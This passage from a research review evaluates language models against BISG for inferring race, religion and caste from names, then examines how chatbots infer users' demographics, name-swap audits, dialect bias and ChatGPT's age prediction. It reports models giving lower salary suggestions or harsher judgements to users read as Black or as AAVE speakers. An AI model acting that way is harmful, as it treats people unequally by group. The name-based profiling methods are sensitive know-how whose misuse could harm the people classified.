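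| Information given | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and county | 83.8 / 83.5 | 78.5 / 80.5 | 76.6 / 80.0 | 78.0 / 78.4 |
| Full name only | 82.8 / 82.3 | 78.2 / 79.6 | 77.0 / 78.5 | not possible |
| Surname and county | 76.0 / 74.3 | 69.9 / 69.1 | 70.4 / 71.3 | 68.2 / 68.9 |
| Surname only | 69.7 / 68.3 | 64.7 / 64.6 | 69.7 / 69.1 | not possible |

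Gemini scored 83.8% in Florida, 15.6 points above standard BISG (68.2%), which doesn't use first or middle names. Adding them raises BISG to 78.0%, so 9.8 of the 15.6 points came from the extra names and only 5.8 from using a language model. When both methods used only surname and county, Gemini led by 7.8 points.

The gap looks even larger in the abstract of the January paper, at 84.7% against 68.2%, but the 84.7% comes from a subsample of 300 voters. BISG scored 79.8% on a Florida subsample of that size.

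About a third of Gemini's lead over standard BISG comes from voters whose surnames are missing from the census table. These voters made up 11% of the two samples. Gemini labelled 86.5% of them correctly, compared with 42.9% for BISG.

The test also handicaps BISG by giving it only the county. Lenders and health plans usually have a full address, and BISG would probably do better with one, especially for Black voters. A more precise location might not help a language model. When Dasanaike replaced the county with a ZIP code in a test on 300 voters, Gemini's accuracy didn't change. Adding party registration raised it by 2 points, or only six voters.

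### Results by group

These are the percentages of each group that the methods identified correctly (recall), using full name and county except in the standard BISG column. Florida is again first.

| | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 | Standard BISG | BISG with first and middle names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4 / 84.4 | 88.5 / 88.2 | 86.8 / 82.4 | 86.8 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 92.9 |
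| Black | 81.7 / 80.0 | 72.2 / 68.3 | 62.8 / 71.4 | 48.8 / 53.1 | 67.0 / 65.2 |
| Hispanic | 92.3 / 84.9 | 91.6 / 85.7 | 92.2 / 84.7 | 88.8 / 77.0 | 93.1 / 81.2 |
| Asian | 72.8 / 84.5 | 61.6 / 79.6 | 64.4 / 81.6 | 48.5 / 60.5 | 60.4 / 74.4 |

Gemini identified a larger share of Black voters than BISG did using the same names, by about 15 percentage points, and a larger share of Asian voters, by 10 to 12 points. BISG identified a larger share of White voters.

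Since most voters are White, this can change which method is more accurate overall. Among the North Carolina voters in the car insurance study by Xin and colleagues, about 69% were White, 24% Black, 5% Hispanic and 2% Asian, excluding those who chose another category. Given that mix and the recall figures, overall accuracy would be about 83% for Gemini and 85% for BISG with first and middle names. Gemini would still be better at finding Black voters, but it would mislabel about twice as many White voters.

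*Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier, independent study that tested 12 older models on a random sample of 100,000 Florida voters, using only their names. GPT-4o labelled 84% of the voters correctly, including 92% of White, 90% of Hispanic, 74% of Asian and 55% of Black voters. The average of the four group figures is 78%, which matches GPT-4o's score with names alone in Dasanaike's balanced Florida sample.

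The two tests differ on which voters GPT-4o misclassifies. In Dasanaike's test with names and counties, it identified 72% of Black voters and 62% of Asian voters. Differences between the prompts may explain some of this, because AlNuaimi and colleagues also asked for the voter's gender and birth date and didn't tell the model it was an expert. They conclude that language models perform well on the Asian and "Other" groups, where older classifiers did badly. Their conclusion is fair for Asian voters, but GPT-4o identified only 6% of the voters in "Other".

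### Thirty-five models

For the larger comparison, Dasanaike used 2,000 voters from each of four states, adding Alabama and South Carolina. Many recent models can work through a problem in text before answering, and this comparison used the lowest reasoning setting that each model allowed. A selection of the results, in percent correct:

| | Florida | North Carolina | Alabama | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
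| Standard BISG | 67.4 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 79.7 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 78.4 | 79.0 | 73.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.2 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 57.5 |

Thirty of the 35 models beat standard BISG in all four states. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version of BISG that also uses first and middle names in all four, and 19 models didn't beat it in any state. Gemini's leads in North Carolina and Alabama are under one point, which could easily be due to chance with 2,000 voters.

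Small models did worst. No model with fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat BISG with first and middle names anywhere. Newer models weren't reliably better than older ones. For example, GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-4o in every state.

More reasoning made some models slightly more accurate and others much less accurate. Across the four states, a high reasoning setting raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.5. It lowered accuracy from 76% to 64% for GPT-5.4, from 74% to 61% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 73% to 33% for GPT-5.4 mini.

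GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the voters White at the high setting, although only 25% were, so it must have labelled at least 88% of the non-White voters White. The extra reasoning may have led it to rely more on the fact that most Americans are White. The prompt doesn't mention that the sample is balanced, and choosing White for an ambiguous name would usually be right in a real electorate. But many of the Hispanic and Asian voters in the sample have unambiguous names.

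Other models make the same kind of error less often. Dasanaike's scores for Gemini 3.0 Flash in Florida imply that about 27% of the voters it labelled White weren't White, while only about 1% of those it labelled Asian weren't Asian.

### The wording of the prompt

Dasanaike also tried six prompts on 2,000 Florida voters. These are the percentages correct for four of them:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 |
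|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.7 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| Default without the "expert" line | 80.8 | 69.3 | 75.1 |
| Default with five labelled examples | 79.8 | 47.8 | 71.1 |
| Minimal, with only name and location | 77.2 | 7.2 | 35.2 |

Under the minimal prompt, 1,842 of GPT-4o's 2,000 answers fell outside the five categories and counted as wrong, so its 7.2% score doesn't measure what it can infer from names. Several models declined to classify some voters or named a group that wasn't on the list.

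The January paper called the method reasonably robust to prompt wording after a test on 300 voters, in which accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3%. That seems right for Gemini but not for GPT-4o, so anyone who changes the prompt or the model should recheck the method's accuracy on people whose race is known.

### Errors and neighbourhood income

Argyle and Barber found that BISG labels Black voters White more often in richer neighbourhoods. A language model doesn't have to combine the name with the area's racial make-up, so its errors could follow income less closely. The table shows how much the odds of labelling a Black voter White rise with each extra $10,000 of median income in the voter's ZIP code area, calculated from Dasanaike's October results:

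| | BISG | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 18% | 7% |
| Alabama | 22% | 9% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 15% |
| Florida | 9% | 11% |

Gemini roughly halves the gradient in three states but not in Florida. The January paper claimed that the model "shows no such gradient" in North Carolina because the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), which is weak evidence of no gradient. The October analysis found a clear gradient there.

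For Hispanic voters, Gemini's gradient is about as steep as BISG's. In Alabama, for example, the odds rise by 15% with Gemini and 13% with BISG. This pattern comes from the names themselves, which vary with income.

### Estimating gaps from a model's labels

Dasanaike used the labels to estimate gaps between each minority group and White voters in Florida and North Carolina on three outcomes: voting frequently, living in an area with above-median income and being a registered Democrat. The table gives the average error in percentage points. BIRDiE is the surname-based correction from McCartan and colleagues.

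| Method | Frequent voting | Richer area | Registered Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini's labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

Gemini's labels gave the best estimates for the two outcomes that depend heavily on where people live. The comparison is a little unfair to BIRDiE because Dasanaike ran it without geography in its outcome model.

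The labels did worse on the party gap, which they understated. In North Carolina, the true gap between Black and White voters was 58.3 points, but Gemini's labels gave 40.5.

BIRDiE and similar corrections need a probability for each group, but Gemini returns only a word. Some other models report the probability of each possible next word, which can be used as the probability of each group. GPT-4o's probabilities rank voters well but are overconfident. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, was 0.16 in Florida, compared with 0.10 for BISG.

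Dasanaike instead uses a language model's labels to train a small classifier on embeddings of the names. The classifier's calibration error was only 0.03, but the test sample was balanced by race. BISG's probabilities are meant for a population with its real racial mix, so BISG should look badly calibrated in a balanced sample. The classifier's probabilities may also need adjusting before anyone uses them on a real electorate.

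The classifier was well calibrated, but its estimates of gaps were poor. Dasanaike randomly assigned every voter a race according to the classifier's probabilities, repeated this 500 times and calculated a range for each gap. The ranges contained the true gap for only five of 12 comparisons on voting and income, and for none of the six on party. The party estimates were off by 24.5 points on average, but their standard error was only 1.8 points.

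These ranges come from the small classifier, whose party estimates were much worse than those from Gemini's own labels. They reflect uncertainty about individual voters, but the classifier's main problem is that it errs in a consistent direction, so a narrow range is not evidence that an estimate is right.

### Are the models just remembering voters?

A model could score well on voter files by having seen the files themselves. North Carolina posts its file online for free, with each voter's name and race. Dasanaike ran several checks for this:

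- **States with less accessible files:** Alabama charges about $37,000 for its file, and South Carolina restricts bulk access. Most models still beat standard BISG in both states.
- **New voters:** Gemini labelled 81.8% of 400 people who first registered in North Carolina in 2025 correctly, compared with 84.5% of 400 who had registered by 2010. The difference is within sampling error.
- **Invented voters:** Dasanaike shuffled first names and surnames within each racial group to create people who aren't in the files. Gemini's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5% in North Carolina and from 83.2% to 84.2% in Florida.
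- **Rare surnames:** Gemini did at least as well on surnames missing from the census table as on common ones.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the models mostly recall individual voters. The shuffling test is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because shuffling can make names easier to classify. For example, if two Asian voters named Mary Anderson and Mei-Ling Zhou swap first names, they become Mei-Ling Anderson and Mary Zhou, and each now has a distinctively Asian first name or surname. This could hide a small drop in accuracy from breaking up memorised names, and accuracy did rise most for Asian voters in both states.

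Memorisation is a bigger concern with public figures. On 1,000 US local officials, Gemini scored 90.4% when given each official's name and city, compared with 88.8% for a method that combined names with photographs and 84.5% for BISG. Without the city, Gemini's score fell to 81.4%, a much larger drop than removing the county caused for ordinary voters. The city may help the model identify a particular official.

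Dasanaike responds that recall should have made Gemini's lead over BISG larger for officials than for voters, but the lead is smaller. This argument isn't very convincing, because about 65% of the officials are White and BISG does best on White people.

### Other countries and categories

Language models can sort names into any categories the prompt lists, including ones that have no official name tables. Their accuracy then depends mostly on how much the groups' names differ.

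In Lebanon, Dasanaike tested 500 voters from each of the seven largest religious sects. Gemini labelled 66.5% correctly, compared with 14% for random guessing. It was right for 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose surnames are very distinctive, and 86% of Shia voters, but for 43% of Greek Orthodox and 34% of Greek Catholic voters, who share many names with each other and with other Christians. The other models scored between 45% and 56% overall. A version of BISG built from the voter file itself, using the same regions, scored about 63%.

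Within India, performance also depends on how clearly names indicate caste. Gemini sorted people into four official caste categories: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. It scored 75.3% on land records from Bihar, where surnames such as Paswan often indicate caste, but 57.7% on village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names have fewer such markers.

Gemini also scored 99.2% at telling Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of India's parliament. All 131 hold seats reserved by law for one group or the other. This is weaker evidence that Gemini can infer a person's group from their name alone, because national politicians are well documented online.

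In several countries Dasanaike had names but no record of each person's group, so the test compared the estimated totals with the census:

| | Census share | Gemini's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims in India | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| Yezidis in Armenia | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Baganda in Uganda | 16.5% | 24.7% |
| Banyankole in Uganda | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Indigenous people in Costa Rica | 2.4% | 0.2% |

The models overestimated Uganda's largest groups, probably because they assigned people with ambiguous names to those groups. In Costa Rica they missed nearly all Indigenous people, many of whom have Spanish names. A better model won't fix this where Indigenous and non-Indigenous people have the same names. The successes need some caution too, because according to the January paper, the samples had only 500 to 1,000 people per country. The Yezidi estimate therefore rests on roughly five to ten people.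 Totals can also be right when individual errors cancel out.

Researchers who have no record of people's groups to check against can compare the answers of several models. Across eight tests in the United States, Lebanon and India, three models agreed most often where they were most accurate. They agreed on 86% of Florida voters but 31% of the Rajasthan village heads. Comparing models can help show whether a task is feasible, but it can't catch errors that the models share, such as labelling Mary Johnson, a Black woman, as White.

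### Using a model to write name lists

It may be safer to ask a language model for lists of typical names than to ask it about each person. Chasalow and colleagues do this in ℓBISG, or list-powered BISG, which uses geography to turn the lists into probabilities.

For Florida, Chasalow and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for common surnames in each racial group, with separate prompts for subgroups such as Chinese or Cuban Americans. They kept the 1,000 surnames that it returned most often for each group. The method then has four steps:

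1. A small neural network learns from embeddings which names belong on each list. It gives every surname in the voter file a score for each list, including surnames on no list.
2. The method groups surnames with similar scores into clusters, 7,500 of them in Florida.
3. It compares where each cluster is common with where each racial group lives, to estimate the share of each group that has a name in the cluster.
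4. It combines those shares with the make-up of a person's area using Bayes' rule, as BISG does.

The scores alone aren't enough because they don't account for how common each group is among Florida voters. For example, the surname Lee is on the model's Asian list, so Lee and similar names get a high Asian score even though Florida has few Asian voters.

Geography can supply the missing information. Suppose two towns have 10,000 residents each. Town A has 400 Asian residents, and 44 of its people have a surname in the cluster that includes Lee. Town B has 2,000 Asian residents, and 120 of its people have one. If *a* is the share of Asian residents with such a name and *o* is the share of everyone else, then:

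- Town A: 400*a* + 9,600*o* = 44
- Town B: 2,000*a* + 8,000*o* = 120

The solution is *a* = 5% and *o* = 0.25%, found without knowing the race of any individual named Lee. In town A, someone with one of these names therefore has a 20 in 44 chance of being Asian, or 45%. In town B, the chance is 100 in 120, or 83%.

This works only if the cluster is equally common among Asian people in both towns, and equally common among everyone else in both towns. That is a weaker assumption than BISG's, which applies to each surname separately. If Hispanic residents have mostly Mexican surnames in one county and mostly Cuban surnames in another, BISG's assumption fails, but ℓBISG's can still hold if both kinds of surname are in the same cluster.

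Poor lists make the estimates less informative. Only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on the model's Asian list were Asian, compared with 64% for a list built from the census table. For the Black lists, the figures were 25% and 46%. The model tended to return common surnames that other groups share.

Chasalow and colleagues also asked a language model, gpt-oss-120b, directly for the probability of each race given a surname, then combined the answer with geography. The table below shows the results for Florida. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the typical error, in percentage points, when BIRDiE used each method to estimate a group's Democratic share by county.

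| | Average precision: BISG | Average precision: ℓBISG | Average precision: direct | Error: ℓBISG | Error: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Black | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Hispanic | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Asian | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

Standard BISG remains better than ℓBISG at identifying Black and Asian voters, so ℓBISG is most useful where no name table exists. For example, the published county tables from the 1900 census counted Asian residents without separating Chinese from Japanese. ℓBISG used lists of Chinese and Japanese surnames to estimate each group's share of every county, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares. However, its high probabilities were overestimates. Only 73% of the people given about a 97% chance of being Japanese were Japanese.

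In Florida, asking the language model directly identified individuals' race or ethnicity at least as well as ℓBISG did for every group. For estimates of the Democratic share of each group in Florida and North Carolina, direct questions gave larger errors than ℓBISG for White and Black voters in both states, but smaller errors for Asian voters in both states and Hispanic voters in North Carolina. In Lebanon, where the outcome was the share of young voters in each sect, ℓBISG had the smaller error for six of the seven sects.

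## What do AI systems infer about their users unasked, and does it change their answers?

Language models pick up hints about who their users are, and these can change their answers. But they rarely infer a user's race from an ordinary conversation. In tests that use real conversations, answers differ little on average between racial groups, and what a user has been talking about affects the advice more than the group they belong to. OpenAI deliberately estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18.

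### How to tell that a model has made a guess

The simplest test is to show a model some text from a user and ask who the user is. But the question may prompt a guess the model wouldn't otherwise have made, and a cautious model may decline to answer even though the text has affected it.

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers, such as the user's gender. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

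A third approach is to change one cue, such as the user's name, and compare the answers. This measures the cue's effect on the answers, which matters most to users, but it can't show whether the model inferred a race or reacted to something else about the cue.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, combined asking with changing the cue. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and law. Some requests came with a note in the chatbot's memory that gave the user's first name or stated their race. Others followed a real earlier conversation, or used African American Vernacular English (AAVE) instead of standard English. The researchers also asked each model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when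 the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| AAVE | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash identified about 80% of Black voters in Dasanaike's tests, but it had their full names and an instruction to classify them. Here the models had only a first name and could answer "Unknown". With no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown", while Llama and OLMo nearly always answered "White".

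A larger model did little better with real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6 to describe the users in 7,481 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people reported their own characteristics. It got the user's ethnicity right 68% of the time, but always choosing the most common group would have been right 73% of the time. It beat that baseline only for gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%).

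When a model does guess a user's race, the guess can be related to its advice. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.2's suggested salary differed by about $1,240 between users it took to be Black and users it took to be White. When users were grouped instead by the race the cue was meant to signal, the difference was about $240 and wasn't statistically significant. On health and legal questions, GPT-5.2's guess made no detectable difference, but the much smaller Llama model's guess shifted the chance of a "yes" by 4 to 5 percentage points.

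This doesn't prove that the guess caused the change. The names that a model recognises as Black may also differ in other ways, such as the income they suggest, and the model may be reacting to those.

### Stereotyped interests

A model can also make inferences about a user that it does not state. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses 14,000 artificial conversations in which a user asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. In some, the user mentions only neutral things such as bread. In others, every message mentions something stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

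After six such messages, a probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B classified 98.8% of users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian, compared with 7.4% of users with neutral interests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. But when users asked "What is my race?", the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group.

Indirect questions revealed more. One simulated user had stereotypically Asian interests but never mentioned Korea or being Asian. When the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", the story featured Korean street food and K-pop.

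Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with a different gender, the probe on Llama identified the wrong gender in up to 39% of cases. The results were worse for Gemma. When users said they were White but had interests linked to another group, its probe identified them as members of that group more often than as White.

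These results probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because few people send six stereotyped messages in a row. The researchers also inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" before reading the activations, which encourages the model to guess. Gemma's probe also became more erratic over the course of neutral conversations, so some of its mistakes may be noise, though noise can't explain a jump from 7% to 99%.

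### Names

A chatbot may get a user's name from a CV, a draft email or its memory of earlier chats. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT, reports that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. OpenAI tested names stored in ChatGPT's memory and names in a user-written profile, and found very similar measures of harmful gender bias for both, with a correlation of 0.97.

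Names can change what a chatbot recommends. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked models about food, clothing and traditions, with and without one of 900 popular first names from 30 countries. They used another model to judge whether each answer leaned towards the country the name came from. Adding a name raised the share of such answers from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. The effect was much stronger for some countries, including Japan and Korea.

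Many names are used in more than one country. Answers to a user named Jun leaned Japanese 20% of the time, Chinese 10% and Filipino 3%. When the researchers asked models to pick one country for each name, the models did not choose Canada for 92.5% of Canadian names, even though they had listed it as a possibility. They mostly chose the United States instead. That may well be the best single guess for a name like Mark, since the US has far more people, but it is wrong for every Canadian with that name. BISG makes the same kind of error when it labels every Johnson in a mostly White suburb White.

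For advice that shouldn't depend on culture, names have less effect. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested seven models on eight tasks, including medical advice, salary advice and judging who was at fault in a personal dispute. For each task, they checked whether answers differed by the user's age, gender or race, which makes 24 comparisons. These are the numbers of comparisons with a statistically significant difference:

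| How the model learned about the user | Significant differences out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the chatbot) | 1 |
| Earlier conversation written by a real person | 9 |
| Explicit statement in the user's own message | 20 |

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a statement such as "I am Black" as a request to take race into account. Few people state their race when they ask about a rash, so tests that rely on explicit statements may exaggerate how much ordinary users' answers differ. The result for names is fairly reassuring because the study collected over 10 million responses, enough to detect small differences.

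### What a name-swap audit measures

Researchers first used name-swapping audits to study discrimination by people. In field experiments cited by Pawar and colleagues, people with ethnically distinctive names got fewer opportunities. To audit a chatbot, researchers ask it for advice as "Tyrone" and then as someone with a typically White name, and treat any difference in the answers as racial. The name is a proxy for race, as in BISG, but it also suggests class, age, region and religion.

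Suppose a chatbot ignores race but suggests $600 less to anyone whose name it associates with poverty. An audit that compares Black names common in poor families with White names common in middle-class families will show a racial gap of $600. A better audit would include Black and White names from both classes, and comparing names within the same class would show no racial gap.

*Name of Thrones*, an audit of how models rank students' names, gives some evidence that names signal more than race. The models ranked East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls, higher in status if they had Western first names. An audit using only Korean first names would therefore give a different result from one using Korean surnames with English first names, even if both were meant to measure how models treat Asian students.

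Audits can also understate a gap. Suppose a model offers $1,000 less to every user it infers is Black, but identifies only 10% of the Black names in the audit as Black. If it never misidentifies a White name as Black, the measured gap is $100. Wrong labels shrink the measured gap in a lending audit in the same way. A small measured gap may therefore mean that the model treats Black and White users alike, or that it failed to infer their race from their names.

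Careful study design can deal with some of these problems. Weeber and colleagues used names from North Carolina's voter file only if at least 90% of the people with the name belonged to the intended group, and they controlled for age and gender when comparing races. Tonneau and colleagues used the 50 most distinctive names for each combination of race and gender from each of three lists. The lists had few names in common but gave almost identical results, so the findings don't depend on a few odd names.

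Agreement between lists doesn't rule out class as the explanation, though, because each list selects the most distinctive names, which may all suggest a similar background. Such lists also leave out Black people with names like Mary Johnson. An audit based on such lists may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats most Black users, even if it shows how the model treats users named Tyrone.

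Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of cue indicating a user's race affected a model's answers more than the race itself. They measured how much each cue changed the model's response to each question. These changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but only 0.66 between different types of cue for the same race.

Which group did better often depended on the cue. For race, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. An audit based on one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues 32% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, because three of the seven sets of cues were lists of names, which nearly always agree with one another and so may have an outsized influence on the majority result.

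OpenAI's correlation of 0.97 shows that a name has a similar effect however it reaches ChatGPT, but not that a user who reveals the same identity through dialect or conversation would get the same treatment.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each instead of an average. They also suggest checking beforehand how strongly each cue signals the intended group and what else it conveys.

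### Dialect

Dialect can affect a model's answers even when the model doesn't connect it with race. The best-known study, by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), compared how language models judged African American English and standard English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models described African Americans fairly positively when race was explicit, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers had trained with human feedback. In one test, models shown a criminal defendant's tweets recommended harsher sentences when the tweets were in African American English.

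Later models still show the bias. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models and found that they linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than text with the same meaning in standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did not carry a consistent penalty, and in some contexts the pattern reversed. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality and race, so the models seem to be reacting partly to a dialect's prestige.

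OLMo 2's results in the tests by Tonneau and colleagues also suggest that guesses about race aren't the whole explanation. The model never identified a user as Black from AAVE, yet AAVE changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Compared with standard English, AAVE raised favourable answers or suggested salaries by 4% and 8% on two tasks and lowered them by 8% on the third.

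This comparison sets AAVE against standard English instead of a dialect associated with White speakers, so the model might be reacting to informal English in general. The cause makes little practical difference to a Black user who writes in AAVE, but it affects how a developer should fix the problem, because training a model not to guess race wouldn't help if it is reacting to informality.

Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models to link character traits with tweets that expressed the same meaning in AAVE or standard English. The bias was greater when a model saw both versions together, and greater still when the researchers labelled the dialects. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not reliably when it compared tweets side by side. A test that scores one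 cover letter at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks applicants against each other.

The cause may lie in several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to standard English.

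### Real conversations

People don't usually announce their race or write in a strong dialect, so the most realistic tests use real conversations. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed each of the 8,011 PRISM conversations before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and pay. The answers shouldn't have depended on who was asking, but Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B responded differently to Black and White users, and to women and men, on more than half of the questions in some subjects.

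Both models suggested lower salaries to most non-White groups than to White users, but the largest average difference was just over $400. Given the same symptoms, they were also more likely to tell most non-White groups to see a doctor.

Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated much of this test in 2026 with three other models and a second set of conversations, and found pay gaps of a similar size. Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and was at most $571. On the yes-or-no subjects, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most about 2.5 out of 50 questions.

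Kearney and colleagues found that answers differed on more than half of the questions in some subjects, but they measured something different from Neplenbroek and colleagues. They recorded the probability of "yes", so a question can count as sensitive to identity if that probability rises from 70% to 73% for one group. Neplenbroek and colleagues recorded the answer itself, which in this example would be "yes" for both groups. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions about which each model was most uncertain, where answers are easiest to change. The study by Neplenbroek and colleagues is a better guide to how often a user would see a different answer.

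Most of the Black participants in PRISM are from Africa, and Kearney and colleagues didn't control for region when they compared ethnic groups. A difference between Black and White users could therefore be a difference between, say, Kenyan and British users, and may not apply to Black Americans.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's characteristics did. People who had been discussing luxury travel got higher salary suggestions, while people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. The researchers compared pairs of users to see how far apart Gemma 3's salary suggestions were on average:

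| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Being in different groups added $3 to $14 to the difference between two people, and discussing different topics added $173 to $184. Two people from the same group who had discussed the same topic were still almost $1,500 apart, so most of the variation came from something else. The topic categories were broad, which may be part of the reason.

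Conversation topics can create a gap between groups without any guess about identity. Younger users in PRISM discussed job searches more often, which lowered the suggested salary and helps explain why they got slightly lower suggestions. Similarly, a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood can produce a racial gap without knowing any applicant's race. But topic explained only part of the differences, since including it in the analysis reduced the influence of users' characteristics by about 14%.

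Writing style also matters. Tonneau and colleagues measured readability with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Readability predicted the answers for every combination of model and task, although the effects on GPT-5.2's health and legal advice were tiny.

A stated location is harder to study because the right answer often depends on it. Salaries are higher in Seattle than in many other places, and employment law varies by state. Tonneau and colleagues gave Black and White users the same locations. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether a model would treat a neighbourhood as a clue to someone's race.

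### Wrong guesses, bad uses and failures to adapt

Better guesses would keep a model from mistaking a man interested in clothing design for a woman and telling him about events for women. But they could worsen the problem when a model correctly infers that a user is Black and then suggests a lower salary, because the fault there is in how the model uses the information.

Some answers should still take the user's identity into account. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in women but wouldn't usually be an emergency for men. Someone who asks for books about people from her background presumably wants the model to use what she has said about herself.

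Models often fail to use what users have told them about themselves. In the artificial conversations by Neplenbroek and colleagues, some users gave their age at the start and later asked for advice that depended on it. By the end of the conversation, Gemma's answer mentioned the right age group only 38% of the time. Most of the other answers mentioned no age group at all. Good advice can take age into account without mentioning it, so this measure probably overstates how often Gemma failed.

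The researchers tried to correct the models by adjusting their activations. Shifting them towards the identity that the user had stated worked well. When the user hadn't stated one, shifting them towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. In the 2026 tests, telling a model not to base its advice on any user characteristics worked only for political questions.

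*Reading Between the Prompts* sensibly proposes that a model should remember what users say about themselves and stay neutral if they say nothing. Age is an exception, because a chatbot may have good reason to treat a child differently even if the child hasn't given an age or has lied about it.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out an age prediction system for ChatGPT that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system's signals include how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how their usage changes over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth the user entered.

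Since August, the system has automatically put accounts it places under 18 into a version called ChatGPT for Teens (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). This version limits material such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and content that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI's published rule for uncertain cases is to "default to a safer experience", which protects more teenagers but also puts more adults under the teen limits.

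OpenAI's two pages give no error rates. The Decoder reported in March 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder also reported that about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million as adults.

The share of adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers is missing. Even a low rate would affect many people because most users are adults. If a service with 900 million adult users and 100 million minors correctly identified 88% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, it would restrict 88 million minors and 45 million adults. About a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults.

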